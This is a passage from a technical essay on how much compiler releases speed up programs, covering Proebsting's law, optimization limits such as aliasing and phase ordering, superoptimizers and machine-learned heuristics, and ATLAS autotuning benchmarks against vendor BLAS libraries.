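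Code can be far from the hardware ceiling even during the flat stretches between jumps. Stockfish took 77 seconds when compiled with GCC 14, but the same compiler could cut that to 32 seconds if the user allowed it to use the chip's newest instructions. The flat stretches look more like search saturation, because the compiler had no rule that led to the faster code until someone added one.

Some jumps also raise benchmark scores more than they help users. The original Stockfish code uses a compiler extension for 128-bit numbers, which GCC 14 translates efficiently. SPEC disabled it to keep the benchmark portable, so for this multiplication LLVM 22 restored a speed that people who compiled the ordinary version of Stockfish already had. ServeTheHome draws a similar conclusion about marian, a translation program that gained 110% on the Nvidia machine but lost 2% on the AMD one. Even then, the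 Nvidia machine scored only slightly higher than the AMD machine, so LLVM 22 had probably removed a bottleneck specific to the Nvidia chip.

### When a new version is slower

Programs can also lose speed when the compiler changes. In the clang series, the programs gcc and xz lost most of their earlier gains at version 14 and recovered them by version 16. The Perl interpreter ran fastest at -O3 with clang 8, the oldest version in the test. Between versions 16 and 18, the average speed of all eight programs fell by about 3%, equivalent to more than a year and a half of progress at the overall rate.

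The other tests contain similar cases. Belyshev measured a 6.6% loss for the program mgrid, far outside his margin of error. Moving from LLVM 20 to 22 doubled the speed of sealcrypto on one machine but made the board-game program ntest 3.1% slower on another. *Investigating LLVM 22 performance regression* (jabraham17, 2026) describes a significant slowdown in one of the numerical benchmarks for the parallel programming language Chapel after its developers made the same move.

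Replies to *Performance Regression in LLVM* suggest one reason such losses can last. Volunteers do all testing of LLVM releases beyond the basic correctness checks, and there is no official list of benchmarks for them to run. Companies such as Google track their own workloads continuously, but mainly with the settings they use. A fix that helps a SPEC program may slow down something that matters more to the developers.

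Very small timing differences mean little. One reply noted that many of the clang timings were within 0.5% of each other, and that in the writer's experience differences of that size can come from measurement bias, such as where a function happens to land in memory. Default settings can also distort a comparison. jia.je found that ntest took 140 seconds with GCC 14 and 130 with GCC 15, but part of the gain came from a different default for how the program addresses memory. The defaults differed because the GCC 14 came from a Linux distribution and the GCC 15 was self-compiled.

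### What a fixed test leaves out

The same flag can enable different optimizations in different versions of a compiler. At -O1, leela, a Go-playing program, ran 2.4 times as fast with clang 20 as with clang 8. Its time fell to 613 seconds, the same as at -O2 with clang 8. The developers had evidently moved into -O1 some optimizations that were already available at -O2 in 2019. The same happened with xalancbmk, which processes XML documents. The average speedup at -O1 was 1.30×, equivalent to a doubling every 16 years, but part of that gain apparently came from this shift.

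Standard levels also omit some of the strongest optimizations. Link-time optimization lets the compiler work on the whole program instead of file by file. Profile-guided optimization compiles the program, runs it to record which parts run most, and compiles it again with that information. Jambor, Hubička and colleagues, in *Advanced Optimization and New Capabilities of GCC 15*, measured a gain of 15.6% from using both at -O2 on the SPEC CPU2017 integer programs, which is larger than the gain from six years of clang releases at -O3.

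Not all of the 15.6% counts as recent progress, because both techniques have existed for many years. Their own progress has also been mixed. In the test with clang 12, profile-guided builds became only 2% faster between clang 10 and clang 20. With AutoFDO, a variant that takes its profiles from a program in normal use, the newest build was about 1% slower than the one from clang 8. When link-time optimization was new in GCC, Makarov's *GCC-4.5.0 comparison with previous releases* (2010) described it as promising for integer programs but harmful to a few floating-point ones.

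Most of these tests, like Scott's ratio test, do not count gains from compilers' support for new hardware. Makarov's Haswell test did count them, and it produced some of the highest rates in the table.

The old compiler must also be able to build the fixed program. This excludes newer language features, along with programs that became practical only because compilers could make those features fast. In the Racket test, for example, rewriting the Mandelbrot program with newer features made it another 9.5 times as fast. According to samth, this supports the view that most compiler work makes new code fast instead of speeding up code from 20 years ago.

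Using SPEC probably pushes the results the other way. Compiler developers study its programs closely, and ServeTheHome notes that scores tend to rise most soon after a new suite appears. SPEC's rules forbid optimizations that help only its benchmarks, but allow any that would also help other programs with similar code. A developer who looks for such patterns in SPEC will find more of them there than in software nobody has examined. The clang 12 test, on a program outside the suite, showed a far smaller gain than SPEC CPU2017 did.

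### How well the 18 years hold up

Proebsting's estimate that compiler improvements double program speed every 18 years is too optimistic for existing C and C++ programs built at -O2 or -O3. The multi-year tests on real programs mostly show doubling times between about 40 and 110 years, or gains of 0.6% to 1.8% a year. Someone who upgraded an established compiler after 18 years could expect programs to run perhaps 10–40% faster, rather than 100%.

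A rate near Proebsting's 4% is possible under narrower conditions. In Makarov's tests, floating-point programs came close to it between 2007 and 2013 when each compiler could use the best instructions it supported. Individual programs can exceed it for a while if they contain a pattern that compilers have just begun to optimize, as can programs in a language whose implementation was initially slow.

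These tests cannot show whether the law was right when Proebsting proposed it. They include no compiler from before 2002, while his estimate and Scott's ratio test cover the earlier decades, when compilers first gained most of the standard optimizations. The tests also do not support Kapoulkine's remark that the doubling time keeps growing. The clang series from 2019 to 2025 has a shorter doubling time than his series from 2010 to 2020, but the two series use different programs, and removing x264 alone reverses the order.

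## Why general-purpose compilers gain slowly

New compiler versions speed up most existing programs by about 1% a year, even though many run well below the speed the hardware allows. This is partly because strict rules limit what a compiler may change. Compilers also have little time to work on each piece of code, and every optimization takes human effort to write and maintain.

### Behaviour the compiler has to preserve

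A compiler may make a change only if the program still behaves correctly for every input it could receive. Often it cannot prove this, even when the programmer knows that the change is harmless. This C function adds one number to every element of an array:

```c
void add_all(int *a, int *b, int n) {
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        a[i] = a[i] + *b;
}
```

Here `b` is the address of the number to add. The fastest version would read that number once and keep it in the processor. But a caller could pass the address of `a[0]`. If the array holds 1, 1, 1, the loop first changes `a[0]` to 2 and then adds 2 to the other elements, which gives 2, 3, 3. Reading the number only once would give 2, 2, 2. Compiler writers use the term aliasing when two names may refer to the same memory. Unless the compiler can rule out aliasing, it has to reread the number on every pass or add a check for overlap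 before the loop.

C programmers can promise that pointers do not refer to overlapping memory by adding the keyword `restrict`. In the comments on Regehr's blog post *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome*, one programmer calls the effect of a few well-placed `restrict` keywords amazing. Some languages provide this information automatically, but the optimizer also has to use it. According to a comment on the paper by Lopes and Regehr, the early stages of Rust's compiler had a great deal of information about aliasing, but the later stages that did the optimizing had little of it.

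Floating-point arithmetic also restricts the compiler, because the processor rounds after each operation and the order of additions can change the total. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. The fastest way to sum a long list with vector instructions is to keep several running totals and combine them at the end, which changes the order. GCC does this only if the user permits it with a switch such as -ffast-math.

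C compilers get some freedom back by assuming that programs never do anything the language standard leaves undefined, such as letting a signed integer overflow. The gains may be small. In another comment on Regehr's post, Anton Ertl reports that the effects of such optimizations on several versions of a small program ranged from a 5% slowdown to a 4% speedup.

### Algorithms and data layout

The largest gains often come from a better algorithm. To sort a million items, bubble sort needs about 500 billion comparisons, while mergesort needs about 20 million. Compilers do not replace one with the other. According to lecture slides from Pomona College, compilers seldom improve asymptotic efficiency (how quickly running time grows with input size), and choosing the algorithm is up to the programmer.

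To replace a bubble sort with a mergesort, a compiler would first have to recognize the bubble sort, which people can write in many ways. It would also need information about the programmer's other requirements. For example, mergesort normally needs extra memory, and the programmer may have chosen bubble sort to avoid that.

Data layout is similar. Suppose a program stores a million records, each with eight 8-byte numbers, and a loop adds up the first number of every record. Each 64-byte block fetched from memory contains only one number the loop uses. If the program kept all the first numbers together, each block would contain eight. But other parts of the program, perhaps in separately compiled files, may rely on the original layout, and C requires the fields of a record to stay in their declared order.

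### Little time and too many choices

A C compiler usually takes a second or two to compile a medium-sized file. If the file contains 200 functions, that leaves 5 to 10 milliseconds for each. Without a profile from an earlier run, the compiler also has to guess which functions will take up most of the running time, so it spreads its effort over all of them.

General-purpose compilers have to solve hard problems. Lopes and Regehr point out that even choosing the best instructions is intractable in general. Other optimizations, such as copying a function's body into the places that call it, have uncertain benefits and can leave the compiler with more code to process.

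Compilers work in passes, each of which looks for particular kinds of improvement. One pass can create or destroy opportunities for another, so their order matters. Choosing a good order is called the phase-ordering problem. Thirty passes that each run once can be arranged in about 2.7 × 10³² ways, so compiler developers settle for a sequence that usually works well.

Lopes and Regehr show that even two tiny changes can depend on each other. Their example amounts to this:

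```c
unsigned mix(unsigned a, unsigned b) {
    unsigned minus_a = -a, minus_b = -b;
    return (minus_a - minus_b) ^ (minus_a + minus_b);
}
```

The function performs five operations: two negations, a subtraction, an addition and an exclusive-or (`^`). The compiler could calculate the difference as b − a, but this change alone removes no operations because the sum still uses both negations. Calculating the sum as −(a + b) would, on its own, raise the count to six. If the compiler makes both changes, it can remove the two original negations, which leaves four operations.

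LLVM found the four-operation version because one of its developers had let it make the second kind of change, hoping that another change would remove the leftover negations. But when Lopes and Regehr wrote a similar function that also stored the two negated numbers for later use, LLVM increased the operations from three to four. They suggest trying all possible changes together and keeping only those that jointly help. This would work within one pass, but coordinating several passes would need a more thorough method.

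A compiler given more time could search more thoroughly for optimizations. In a 1995 newsgroup message, *Re: 'Superoptimizers'*, one writer said they would gladly let a compiler run for a week to get better benchmark results, and knew of several optimizations that developers had scaled back because they took too long. But few programmers would wait ten times as long for a compile to make a program run 5% faster, since they may compile the same code dozens of times a day.

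### Few optimizations repay their upkeep

Compiler developers also have limited time to work on optimizations. Lopes and Regehr list other demands on them, including fixing bugs, supporting new languages and chips, and dealing with security flaws such as Spectre and Meltdown. By 2018, the part of LLVM that makes small local replacements like those in `mix` had grown to 30,000 lines of C++, and the random program generator Csmith had exposed more bugs there than in any other file. Each new rule adds to this code and can interact badly with the others, for example when two rules keep undoing each other's changes indefinitely.

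New ideas from research can also be hard to adopt. In Glew's message *Re: Optimizing Across && And \|\|* (1995), someone who had been responsible for a production compiler's optimizer explains that the team read the published papers and had based its original design on the best research available. The team could rarely use newer results, because most would have required redesigning the optimizer.

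Lopes and Regehr say that little has been written about the economics of compiler optimization, and name a 2001 paper by Arch Robison as the exception. According to a commenter on Regehr's post, the paper argues that optimization is only a small part of a compiler as a product, so it is unclear whether a commercial vendor would or should give it much weight. The incentive can be weaker still for makers of phone and appliance chips, who often include the compiler with the chip. Money spent on the compiler then brings in no direct revenue and could have gone into the chip itself.

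A high rate of improvement is hard to sustain. An optimization that makes one program in 50 run 2% faster, and does nothing for the rest, raises the average speed by 0.04%. To reach Proebsting's 4% a year, developers would have to add 100 new optimizations like this every year and keep the old ones working.

Regehr argues that the economics of compiler optimization are excellent. Perhaps a few thousand people work on it, nearly everyone who uses a computer benefits, and the alternative is to spend far more on hardware or on programmers who write faster code. Both arguments can be right, because most of the benefit goes to users and not to whoever pays for the work. Optimization can therefore be worth much more to society than to the vendor, who then does too little of it. Google and Apple partly avoid this problem because they fund LLVM and also run a great deal of their own software, though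 the commenter who summarized Robison's paper adds that this may skew development towards what their programs need.

### How much speed the compiler leaves behind

*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) notes that the miniaturization of computer components has produced much of the growth in computer performance. As miniaturization slows, the speed that software leaves unused becomes more valuable. The matrix multiplication from the opening section, which also appears in Leiserson's 2018 MIT lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, shows how much of that unused speed a compiler could recover.

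| Step | Speedup | Could a compiler do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting Python in C | 18 | No, although a compiler for Python could gain part of it |
| Reordering the loops | 6.5 | Yes, if it can prove that the matrices do not overlap |
| Compiling at -O2 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Using all 18 cores | 18 | Partly, but it cannot know whether the other cores are free |
| Dividing the work into blocks | 2.3 | In principle, but the best division depends on the caches |
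| Allowing the chip's vector instructions | 1.9 | Yes, once it knows which chip will run the program |
| Vector instructions by hand, with other tuning | 1.8 | In principle |

From the first C version to the last, the program became about 3,000 times faster. The compiler contributed a factor of about 6 and the additional cores a factor of 18. The remaining factor of 27 came from people reordering the loops, dividing up the work and writing vector instructions.

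The rules about preserving behaviour explain little of that 27. Reordering the loops as in the table keeps the additions for each element of the result in the same order, so even the rounding stays the same. Compilers have more trouble finding the right version and recognizing that it is faster.

In matrix multiplication, simple loops access memory about 16.8 million times to compute one row of the result, which has 4,096 elements. They need only about 530,000 accesses, 32 times fewer, to compute a 64-by-64 block with the same number of elements. This is a reason to divide the matrix into blocks, but it doesn't determine how large they should be. In Leiserson's tests, the program took 6.74 seconds with blocks of size 4, 1.74 with size 32, 2.33 with size 64 and 2.13 with size 128. Because the time goes down, up and down again, a simple formula could easily miss the best size. Leiserson advises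 experimenting, which an ordinary compiler cannot do because it never runs the program.

### Do optimizing compilers still matter?

Bernstein (2015) argues in *The death of optimizing compilers* that optimizing compilers are losing their purpose. In his view, specialists optimize the hot code, which takes up most of the running time, by hand, and the rest takes too little time to be worth optimizing.

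He supports this with an example. A computer takes 400 milliseconds to open a file, 800 to display it and 400 to clean up afterwards. When processors become twice as fast, the user opens a file twice as big. Displaying it still takes 800 milliseconds, but the other two steps together take 400 instead of 800, and 200 after processor speed and file size double again. The share of time spent on the display rises from 50% to 67% and then 80%. As computing gets cheaper and people process more data, the time becomes concentrated in a few small pieces of code.

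Bernstein also thinks that compilers are getting worse at handling those pieces. Processors have moved further from the simple machine that programming languages are based on. Compilers deal with some of the changes, such as overlapping the execution of instructions, but he considers vector instructions, many cores and layered memory much harder. He quotes a compiler developer's claim that compilers are so close to optimal on most machines that only small improvements remain, and says it is wrong. The matrix multiplication supports Bernstein, since it ran at 0.3% of the machine's peak when compiled at -O2.

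Regehr replies that people who can optimize code well by hand are scarce and expensive, and that their code costs more to maintain. If a compiler makes a program 50% faster, much less of it needs optimizing by hand. Optimization also makes programs smaller, which matters in cheap devices with little storage even if the code seldom runs. He also expects most future software to use high-level languages that depend on the optimizer to remove the overhead of their abstractions.

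They also disagree about how common hot spots are. Regehr cites Daniel Berlin, who works on compilers at Google and disputes Bernstein's division into hot and cold code. In the comments, Svilen Kanev, whose team profiles software across Google's data centers, points to published figures showing that running time is spread over many functions. Another commenter takes these figures to mean that about 400 functions together account for 80% of the time. Making one of them infinitely fast would then save only 0.2% on average, while a compiler that made them all 10% faster would speed up the whole system by about 8%.

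A third commenter objects that any mature program would have a flat profile because its developers have already fixed the hot spots. Bernstein anticipated evidence of flat profiles and argues that they are disappearing, since optimization converges while the amount of data keeps growing. Google's figures show that flat profiles had not disappeared from one of the world's largest collections of software, but they provide little evidence about programs that spend nearly all their time multiplying matrices.

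In a comment on Regehr's post, Ertl gave an example of how much programmers can speed up hot code beyond what the compiler does. He compiled a program from the 1982 book *Writing Efficient Programs* with GCC 5.2 at -O3. The book's changes to the source code made it 2.7 times as fast as compiler optimization alone. Ertl and others then doubled that speed by writing parts in assembly language. At least for this program, the book's advice was still useful after more than 30 years of compiler development.

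Regehr agrees with Bernstein that people should tune hot loops by hand when the compiler's output is too slow. They mostly disagree about the value of compilers for everything else, where Regehr has the stronger case. Turning off optimization would make the SPEC CPU2017 programs that da Silva and colleagues tested about 2.4 times slower. Compilers can provide this speedup and still improve slowly, because most of it comes from optimizations they have had for decades. Users would lose that speedup if they followed Bernstein's advice for code that specialists never tune.

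Bill Pugh of the University of Maryland has asked whether optimization work is still relevant. Lopes and Regehr cite him and Bernstein as arguing that the work is not worth continuing if even 4% a year is too much to expect. Lopes and Regehr suspect that neither argument was entirely serious. They answer that users clearly prefer fast code and that high-level languages need aggressive optimization to run fast. The point about high-level languages is stronger, because these languages create new work for compiler writers even if old programs gain nothing. LLVM's rules, for example, were not particularly tuned to the patterns that Rust and Julia produce.

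Some approaches fall between leaving everything to the compiler and writing assembly by hand. The blog post *Humans and compilers need each other* compares optimization to chess at a time when a strong player using a strong program could beat either one alone. Bernstein's talk ends with the idea that the programmer would write a clear but slow program and then tell the system which transformations to apply. His page *Some relevant literature* traces this idea to a 1974 paper by Donald Knuth.

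### Searching for better code automatically

Another response is to let software discover the optimizations. A superoptimizer takes a short piece of code and searches for the most efficient equivalent. Lopes and Regehr trace the idea back to a 1979 program by Fraser that replaced pairs of adjacent instructions with a single instruction where possible.

Henry Massalin's 1987 superoptimizer tries every possible sequence of machine instructions, shortest first. The number of sequences grows quickly with length. If each position could hold any of 100 instructions, there would be 100 million sequences of four and 10¹⁶ sequences of eight. At a million per second, checking every sequence of four would take under two minutes, and checking every sequence of eight would take about 300 years. STOKE, a later tool, makes random changes to a program and keeps those that look promising, so it can explore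 longer pieces of code but may miss the best version. Souper works in LLVM's intermediate language, the form in which LLVM does most of its optimizing. It constructs replacements using a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true.

These tools also differ in how they check their results. Massalin's tool relies on tests, which are fast but can miss an error. Two routines that take a 64-bit number might agree on every input except one, and random tests would almost certainly miss that input. STOKE and Souper are sound, meaning they accept only replacements they can prove correct, apart from bugs in the tools themselves. Some tools combine the two methods, using quick tests to reject most candidates and a solver to check the rest.

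Here is the kind of replacement involved:

```
((x << 31) >> 31) + 1    becomes    ~x & 1
```

Both versions isolate the lowest bit of a signed 32-bit number and flip it. The first shifts that bit to the top and back, which gives 0 or −1, and then adds 1. The second uses two operations instead of three. If all operations take equally long, the second is 1.5 times as fast. But if the first accounts for 1% of a program's running time, replacing it makes the whole program only 1.003 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

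Lopes and Regehr want to run such searches in advance, turn the discoveries into general rules and build those rules into the compiler. Users would get the benefit of a long search without waiting for it, and solvers would catch many of the mistakes people make when writing rules by hand. Each optimization would take less work to develop, but this would do less to increase the speedups, which are small for most optimizations.

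Other systems leave the compiler's optimizations as they are and search for better ways to use them. A compiler with 100 on/off switches has about 10³⁰ possible combinations. OpenTuner, a framework from MIT, can try many of them and time the results. MILEPOST, a research version of GCC, used earlier trials to predict which settings would suit a new program. Correctness depends on the compiler itself, although unusual combinations are more likely to expose its bugs. One program may gain far more than a whole benchmark suite does, as with Digital's separate switches for each SPEC95 program.

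Machine learning can also make decisions inside the compiler. Lopes and Regehr observed in 2018 that most of this research tried to improve existing heuristics, such as when to inline a function, instead of finding new optimizations. Google's MLGO, from 2021, for example, trains neural networks to decide which functions LLVM inlines and which values it keeps in the processor's registers. A bad decision can make the program slow or large but not incorrect, because the network only chooses among changes that LLVM already treats as safe. Google reported that using MLGO for register decisions let large data-center programs handle 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second. That gain is worthwhile for a company with Google's computing bill, but it equals roughly a year of ordinary compiler progress.

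AlphaDev, which DeepMind published in 2023, searched for entire short sorting routines. It built them one assembly instruction at a time, and its training rewarded both speed and correct output on test inputs. Tests are more convincing for short sorts than for most code, since five different numbers have only 120 possible orders. LLVM's developers added the resulting routines to its standard C++ library. DeepMind reported that they made sorting up to 70% faster for short sequences but only about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000 elements. A long sort uses the short routines only for its smallest pieces and spends most of its time on other work.

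Reordering the loops and dividing the work into blocks together made the matrix multiplication 15 times faster. A superoptimizer that replaces a few instructions at a time cannot make either change, however long it runs, because both involve the structure of the whole computation.

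## ATLAS and the self-tuning numerical libraries

ATLAS (Automatically Tuned Linear Algebra Software) is a library of matrix routines that tunes itself to the computer it runs on. During installation it generates many versions of matrix multiplication, times them and keeps the fastest. The versions differ in how they order the loops' work and divide it into blocks, which superoptimizers cannot change. ATLAS can change them because its developers know in advance what the routine has to compute, so the software does not have to infer this from existing code.

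*Automatically Tuned Linear Algebra Software* (Whaley and Dongarra, 1998) explains that the ATLAS project began because its developers needed fast matrix multiplication on Pentium PCs running Linux. A 2017 University of Texas lecture, *ATLAS Library Generator*, credits ATLAS with popularizing autotuning.

ATLAS implements the Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms (BLAS), a standard set of routines that much scientific software calls. Hardware vendors also offer their own fast versions. *Automated Empirical Optimizations of Software and the ATLAS project* (Whaley, Petitet and Dongarra, 2000) reports that tuning typically speeds up vector-vector operations by 0–15% and matrix-vector operations by 10–300%, and can make matrix-matrix operations orders of magnitude faster. The difference comes from how often the processor can reuse data. Multiplying an n×n matrix by a vector uses each element of the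 matrix only once, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. Multiplying two n×n matrices uses each element n times, so good code can do most of the work on data already in the cache.

### How ATLAS tunes itself

ATLAS starts by measuring the machine. To find the size of the level-1 cache, the smallest and fastest cache, it times a fixed number of memory accesses over smaller and smaller areas of memory and looks for the largest drop in time. It tries only powers of two, so it would probably report a 48 KB cache as 32 KB. Other short tests estimate how long a multiplication takes and how many registers (slots for the numbers the processor is working on) compiled code can use, and check whether the chip can multiply and add in one instruction.

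A generator then writes C code that multiplies two small square blocks. Its settings include the block size and the register tile, the small rectangle of the result that stays in registers while the code adds to it. An m×n tile needs mn + m + n registers and performs mn multiply-adds for every m + n numbers it loads. Nearly square tiles are usually better: a 4×4 tile uses 24 registers and does 16 multiply-adds for 8 loads, while a 15×1 tile uses 31 registers and does only 15 multiply-adds for 16 loads.

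The generator can also unroll a loop by writing out several passes one after another. This saves the work of counting and jumping back, but the longer code must still fit in the instruction cache. On chips with separate multiply and add instructions, another setting puts other instructions between a multiplication and the addition that needs its result.

ATLAS searches these settings mostly one at a time. *Is Search Really Necessary to Generate High-Performance BLAS?*, by Yotov, Li and colleagues, describes the order based on the source code. ATLAS picks the block size first, using reasonable guesses for everything else, then the register tile, the unrolling and the spacing of instructions. On a machine with 32 registers and a 32 KB cache, these four settings have roughly 110,000 combinations, but searching the settings in turn takes only about 100 timings. This shortcut can miss the best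 combination, because the best value of one setting may depend on another.

The timings have to resemble real use. For 50×50 matrices on a Pentium II, Whaley and Dongarra measured 87 million operations per second when the data had to come from main memory, and 164 million when repeated runs had left it in the cache. A search that timed code with the data already in the cache could pick a version that runs slowly in real programs, so ATLAS clears the cache before each test.

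After timing the candidate kernels, ATLAS installs the fastest one inside fixed code that copies large matrices into contiguous blocks and calls the kernel on each pair of blocks. ATLAS builds its other matrix-matrix routines from matrix multiplication, so they benefit from the same search. Whaley and Dongarra say a typical installation takes one to two hours for each numerical precision. PHiPAC, an earlier project from Berkeley, also generated and timed matrix multiplication code, but it tuned each variant of the operation separately, and installing it usually took days.

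### The best block size for a 32 KB cache

A 32 KB cache holds 4,096 numbers of 8 bytes each. Suppose the kernel multiplies a block of matrix A by a block of matrix B and adds the result to a block of matrix C. If all three N×N blocks had to stay in the cache, then

3N² ≤ 4,096, so N is at most 36.

Whaley and Dongarra call it a common misconception that this arrangement makes the best use of the cache. Their kernel goes through B one column at a time and finishes each number in C before starting the next, so only the block of A has to stay. If that block could use the whole cache,

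N² ≤ 4,096, so N is at most 64.

The larger block is better because the kernel uses each number more often before replacing it. Multiplying two 1,000×1,000 matrices in N×N blocks takes about 2 × 1,000³ / N loads into the cache, which is 56 million for N = 36 and 31 million for N = 64.

A 64×64 block fills the cache. In Whaley and Dongarra's ideal, the cache also holds two columns of B and one cache line (the unit in which a cache fetches data) of C, which gives N = 62 if a line holds four numbers. ATLAS chooses the block size by timing rather than by calculating this limit. On a machine with this cache, it times blocks whose sides are multiples of 4 from 16 to 64, and it selected 64 on Yotov and colleagues' two machines with 32 KB caches. Losing a few numbers from the cache evidently slowed the computation less than using a smaller block would have.

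### Speed against compilers and vendors

Whaley and Dongarra compared ATLAS with vendor libraries and with the standard Fortran version of the BLAS, which its developers wrote as a reference without trying to make it fast. These are the results for 500×500 matrices of 8-byte numbers, in millions of operations per second:

| Machine | Compiled reference code | Vendor library | ATLAS | ATLAS's speedup over reference | ATLAS's speedup over vendor | ATLAS's share of peak |
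|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEC AlphaStation 600 | 86 | 289 | 315 | 3.7 | 1.09 | 59% |
| HP PA8000 | 39 | 543 | 595 | 15.4 | 1.10 | 83% |
| IBM Power2 | 153 | 472 | 446 | 2.9 | 0.95 | 83% |
| Pentium Pro | 18 | 145 | 146 | 8.0 | 1.01 | 73% |
| Pentium II | 22 | 187 | 207 | 9.6 | 1.11 | 69% |
| SGI R5000 | 14 | 66 | 106 | 7.5 | 1.60 | 30% |
| SGI R10000 | 99 | 288 | 319 | 3.2 | 1.11 | 82% |

ATLAS's geometric mean speedup over the reference code is 6.1×, a gain that would take compilers 47 years at Proebsting's rate. Its advantage over the vendors' own libraries was much smaller, averaging about 7% across these seven machines and four others without reference timings. That is less than two years of progress at Proebsting's rate. Without the SGI R5000, the lead falls to 3%.

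Some of the vendor baselines were weak. Intel did not officially supply a BLAS for Linux, so the Pentium comparisons use an unofficial version. On the HP 9000/735, ATLAS was three times as fast as the vendor library, but Whaley and Dongarra did not have HP's best library for that machine.

ATLAS was more useful for the less prominent routines. On a 200 MHz Sun Ultra2, Sun's library was 8% faster than ATLAS at general matrix multiplication, but ATLAS was 2.1 times as fast at multiplying by a triangular matrix, a routine that Sun had apparently tuned less.

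Whole calculations gained less than the kernel. On the HP PA8000, the kernel was 15.4 times as fast as the reference version, but LU factorization, a standard step in solving systems of equations, was 2.9 times as fast for matrices of the same size. The factorization program already divided the matrix into narrow strips, so even the reference code used the cache better there. The program also did some of its work outside matrix multiplication.

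ATLAS performed poorly on two systems. On Intel's i860 it could not exceed 12 million operations per second, while the vendor's routine ran at more than 40 million. Whaley and Dongarra blamed the C compiler, because the kernel ran much faster after they rewrote it in Fortran. On the Cray T3E they could not tell whether the cause was the compiler or the lack of a level-3 cache. ATLAS did many of a compiler's usual jobs itself, but it still needed a compiler that used the processor's instructions and registers well.

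### Kernels that people contributed

ATLAS also accepts handwritten kernels. According to its guide for contributors, it times the supplied and generated versions to select among them. Whaley and colleagues recommended combining handwritten kernels with a generator, because a generator is flexible but hard for outsiders to extend, while a specialist can write a kernel for one processor without understanding the rest of the package.

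Yotov and colleagues measured how much these contributions mattered by comparing the complete ATLAS package with a version restricted to generated code. They also tested a version that replaced the search with a formula. The table shows the speed of the block kernel on ten processors, in millions of operations per second.

| Processor | Original formula | Revised formula | Search | Complete ATLAS |
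|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEC Alpha 21264 | 1,189 | – | 1,281 | 1,491 |
| IBM Power 3 | 1,225 | – | 1,264 | 1,257 |
| IBM Power 4 | 3,400 | – | 3,468 | 3,468 |
| SGI R12K | 442 | – | 459 | 464 |
| Sun UltraSPARC IIIi | 1,149 | – | 986 | 1,695 |
| Intel Itanium 2 | 1,806 | – | 4,028 | 4,891 |
| AMD Opteron 240 | 1,282 | 2,050 | 2,072 | 2,608 |
| AMD Athlon MP | 1,239 | 1,544 | 1,531 | 2,512 |
| Intel Pentium III | 841 | 916 | 894 | 951 |
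| Intel Pentium 4 | 913 | 1,445 | 1,504 | 3,317 |

The complete ATLAS package, which could also use hand-written kernels and predefined settings, was on average 28% faster than search alone, mostly because of the kernels. It gained almost nothing on the two IBM chips and the SGI R12K, but it was 2.2 times as fast on the Pentium 4. Contributors had written kernels that used that chip's new SSE2 vector instructions, which ATLAS's generator could not produce and the C compiler did not add.

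### Was the search necessary?

Yotov and colleagues kept ATLAS's generator and replaced only the search. Any difference in speed therefore came from the settings. Their formula calculates the settings from the machine's measured properties. For the IBM Power 4, whose 32 KB cache has 256 lines of 16 numbers each, it gives this condition for the block size with a 4×4 register tile:

⌈N²/16⌉ + 3 × ⌈4N/16⌉ + 4 ≤ 256.

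The terms count the cache lines needed for the block of A, for strips of data the kernel uses alongside it, and for one register tile. Each ⌈ ⌉ rounds up to a whole number of lines. The largest N that satisfies the condition is 57, which the formula reduces to 56 so that the tiles fit evenly. The search had chosen 64, which made the kernel only 2% faster.

The formula took no measurable time, while the search took about nine minutes on the Alpha and eight and a half hours on the Itanium 2. On most processors not designed by Intel or AMD, the formula's code ran within about 7% of the speed of the search's code. On the UltraSPARC, the formula's code was 17% faster because ATLAS had measured the 64 KB cache as 16 KB and never tried a large enough block.

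The formula did badly on the Itanium 2, where its code ran at less than half the speed, because it chose blocks for the level-1 cache, which doesn't hold floating-point numbers on this chip. It also did badly on three of the four x86 processors. Because only eight registers were available, it allowed at most a 2×1 tile, but the search had found that a 6×1 tile was much faster on the Opteron.

This discovery was partly luck. The search had set the generator to assume a combined multiply-add instruction, which the Opteron does not have. The resulting code appeared to need too many registers, but GCC rearranged it to fit into eight. The Opteron could then reorder the instructions as it ran, so the generator did not have to space them out. Yotov and colleagues added a rule for such processors to their formula, which brought it within 4% of the search on all four x86 chips.

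They concluded that compilers could use formulas to generate excellent code, at least for the BLAS. The results support this for processors the formula already describes. But the search's results had revealed the x86 mistake, and without them the formula might have kept using 2×1 tiles. In *Learning Models in Self-Optimizing Systems*, Singh and Weaver object that building such a model by hand requires a deep understanding of both the processor and the algorithm, and can take years. Once built, though, the same formula can serve many machines, whereas ATLAS must repeat its search on each one.

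ATLAS's search also missed the best settings that its code generator could produce. On the Pentium 4 it selected a 3×1 tile, but a 5×1 tile would have been 7% faster. The search also capped the block size at 80, which ruled out blocks that suited larger caches. On the Itanium 2, a block size of 360 reached about 4,600 million operations per second, 14% more than the search achieved. A general-purpose library might avoid such large blocks, because they can slow down other routines that call the kernel on smaller matrices.

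### Searching over algorithms

Formulas are harder to devise when the optimizer also has to choose the algorithm. FFTW, a library by Matteo Frigo and Steven Johnson, makes this choice for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. A transform of 1,024 points can be split into 64 transforms of 16 points, some multiplications, and then 16 transforms of 64 points. It can also be split into two rounds of 32 transforms of 32 points. The smaller transforms can be split again, which gives 512 possibilities even if one counts only the ordered lists of factors. These possibilities need broadly similar amounts of arithmetic but access memory in different orders.

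FFTW can time several of these plans on the user's machine and keep the fastest. Whaley and colleagues believed it was the first successful library of this kind. FFTW won the 1999 Wilkinson Prize for Numerical Software, according to Yelick, Vuduc and Demmel in *Code Synthesis for Automatic Tuning*. SPIRAL applies the idea to a wider range of signal-processing transforms. It searches over mathematical formulas for each transform and generates code from them.

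Yotov and colleagues did not know whether a formula could replace the search in FFTW and SPIRAL. Their test covered one algorithm with about ten settings, whereas FFTW and SPIRAL search among ways of splitting a transform, which produce programs with different structures.

### Goto's kernels and BLIS

ATLAS automated the tuning of matrix multiplication, but Kazushige Goto showed that an expert could tune it better by hand. On the Alpha processor in Yotov and colleagues' test, the complete ATLAS package was slightly faster than DEC's own library because it included kernels that Goto had written. Goto also wrote his own library, GotoBLAS, which other developers now maintain as OpenBLAS.

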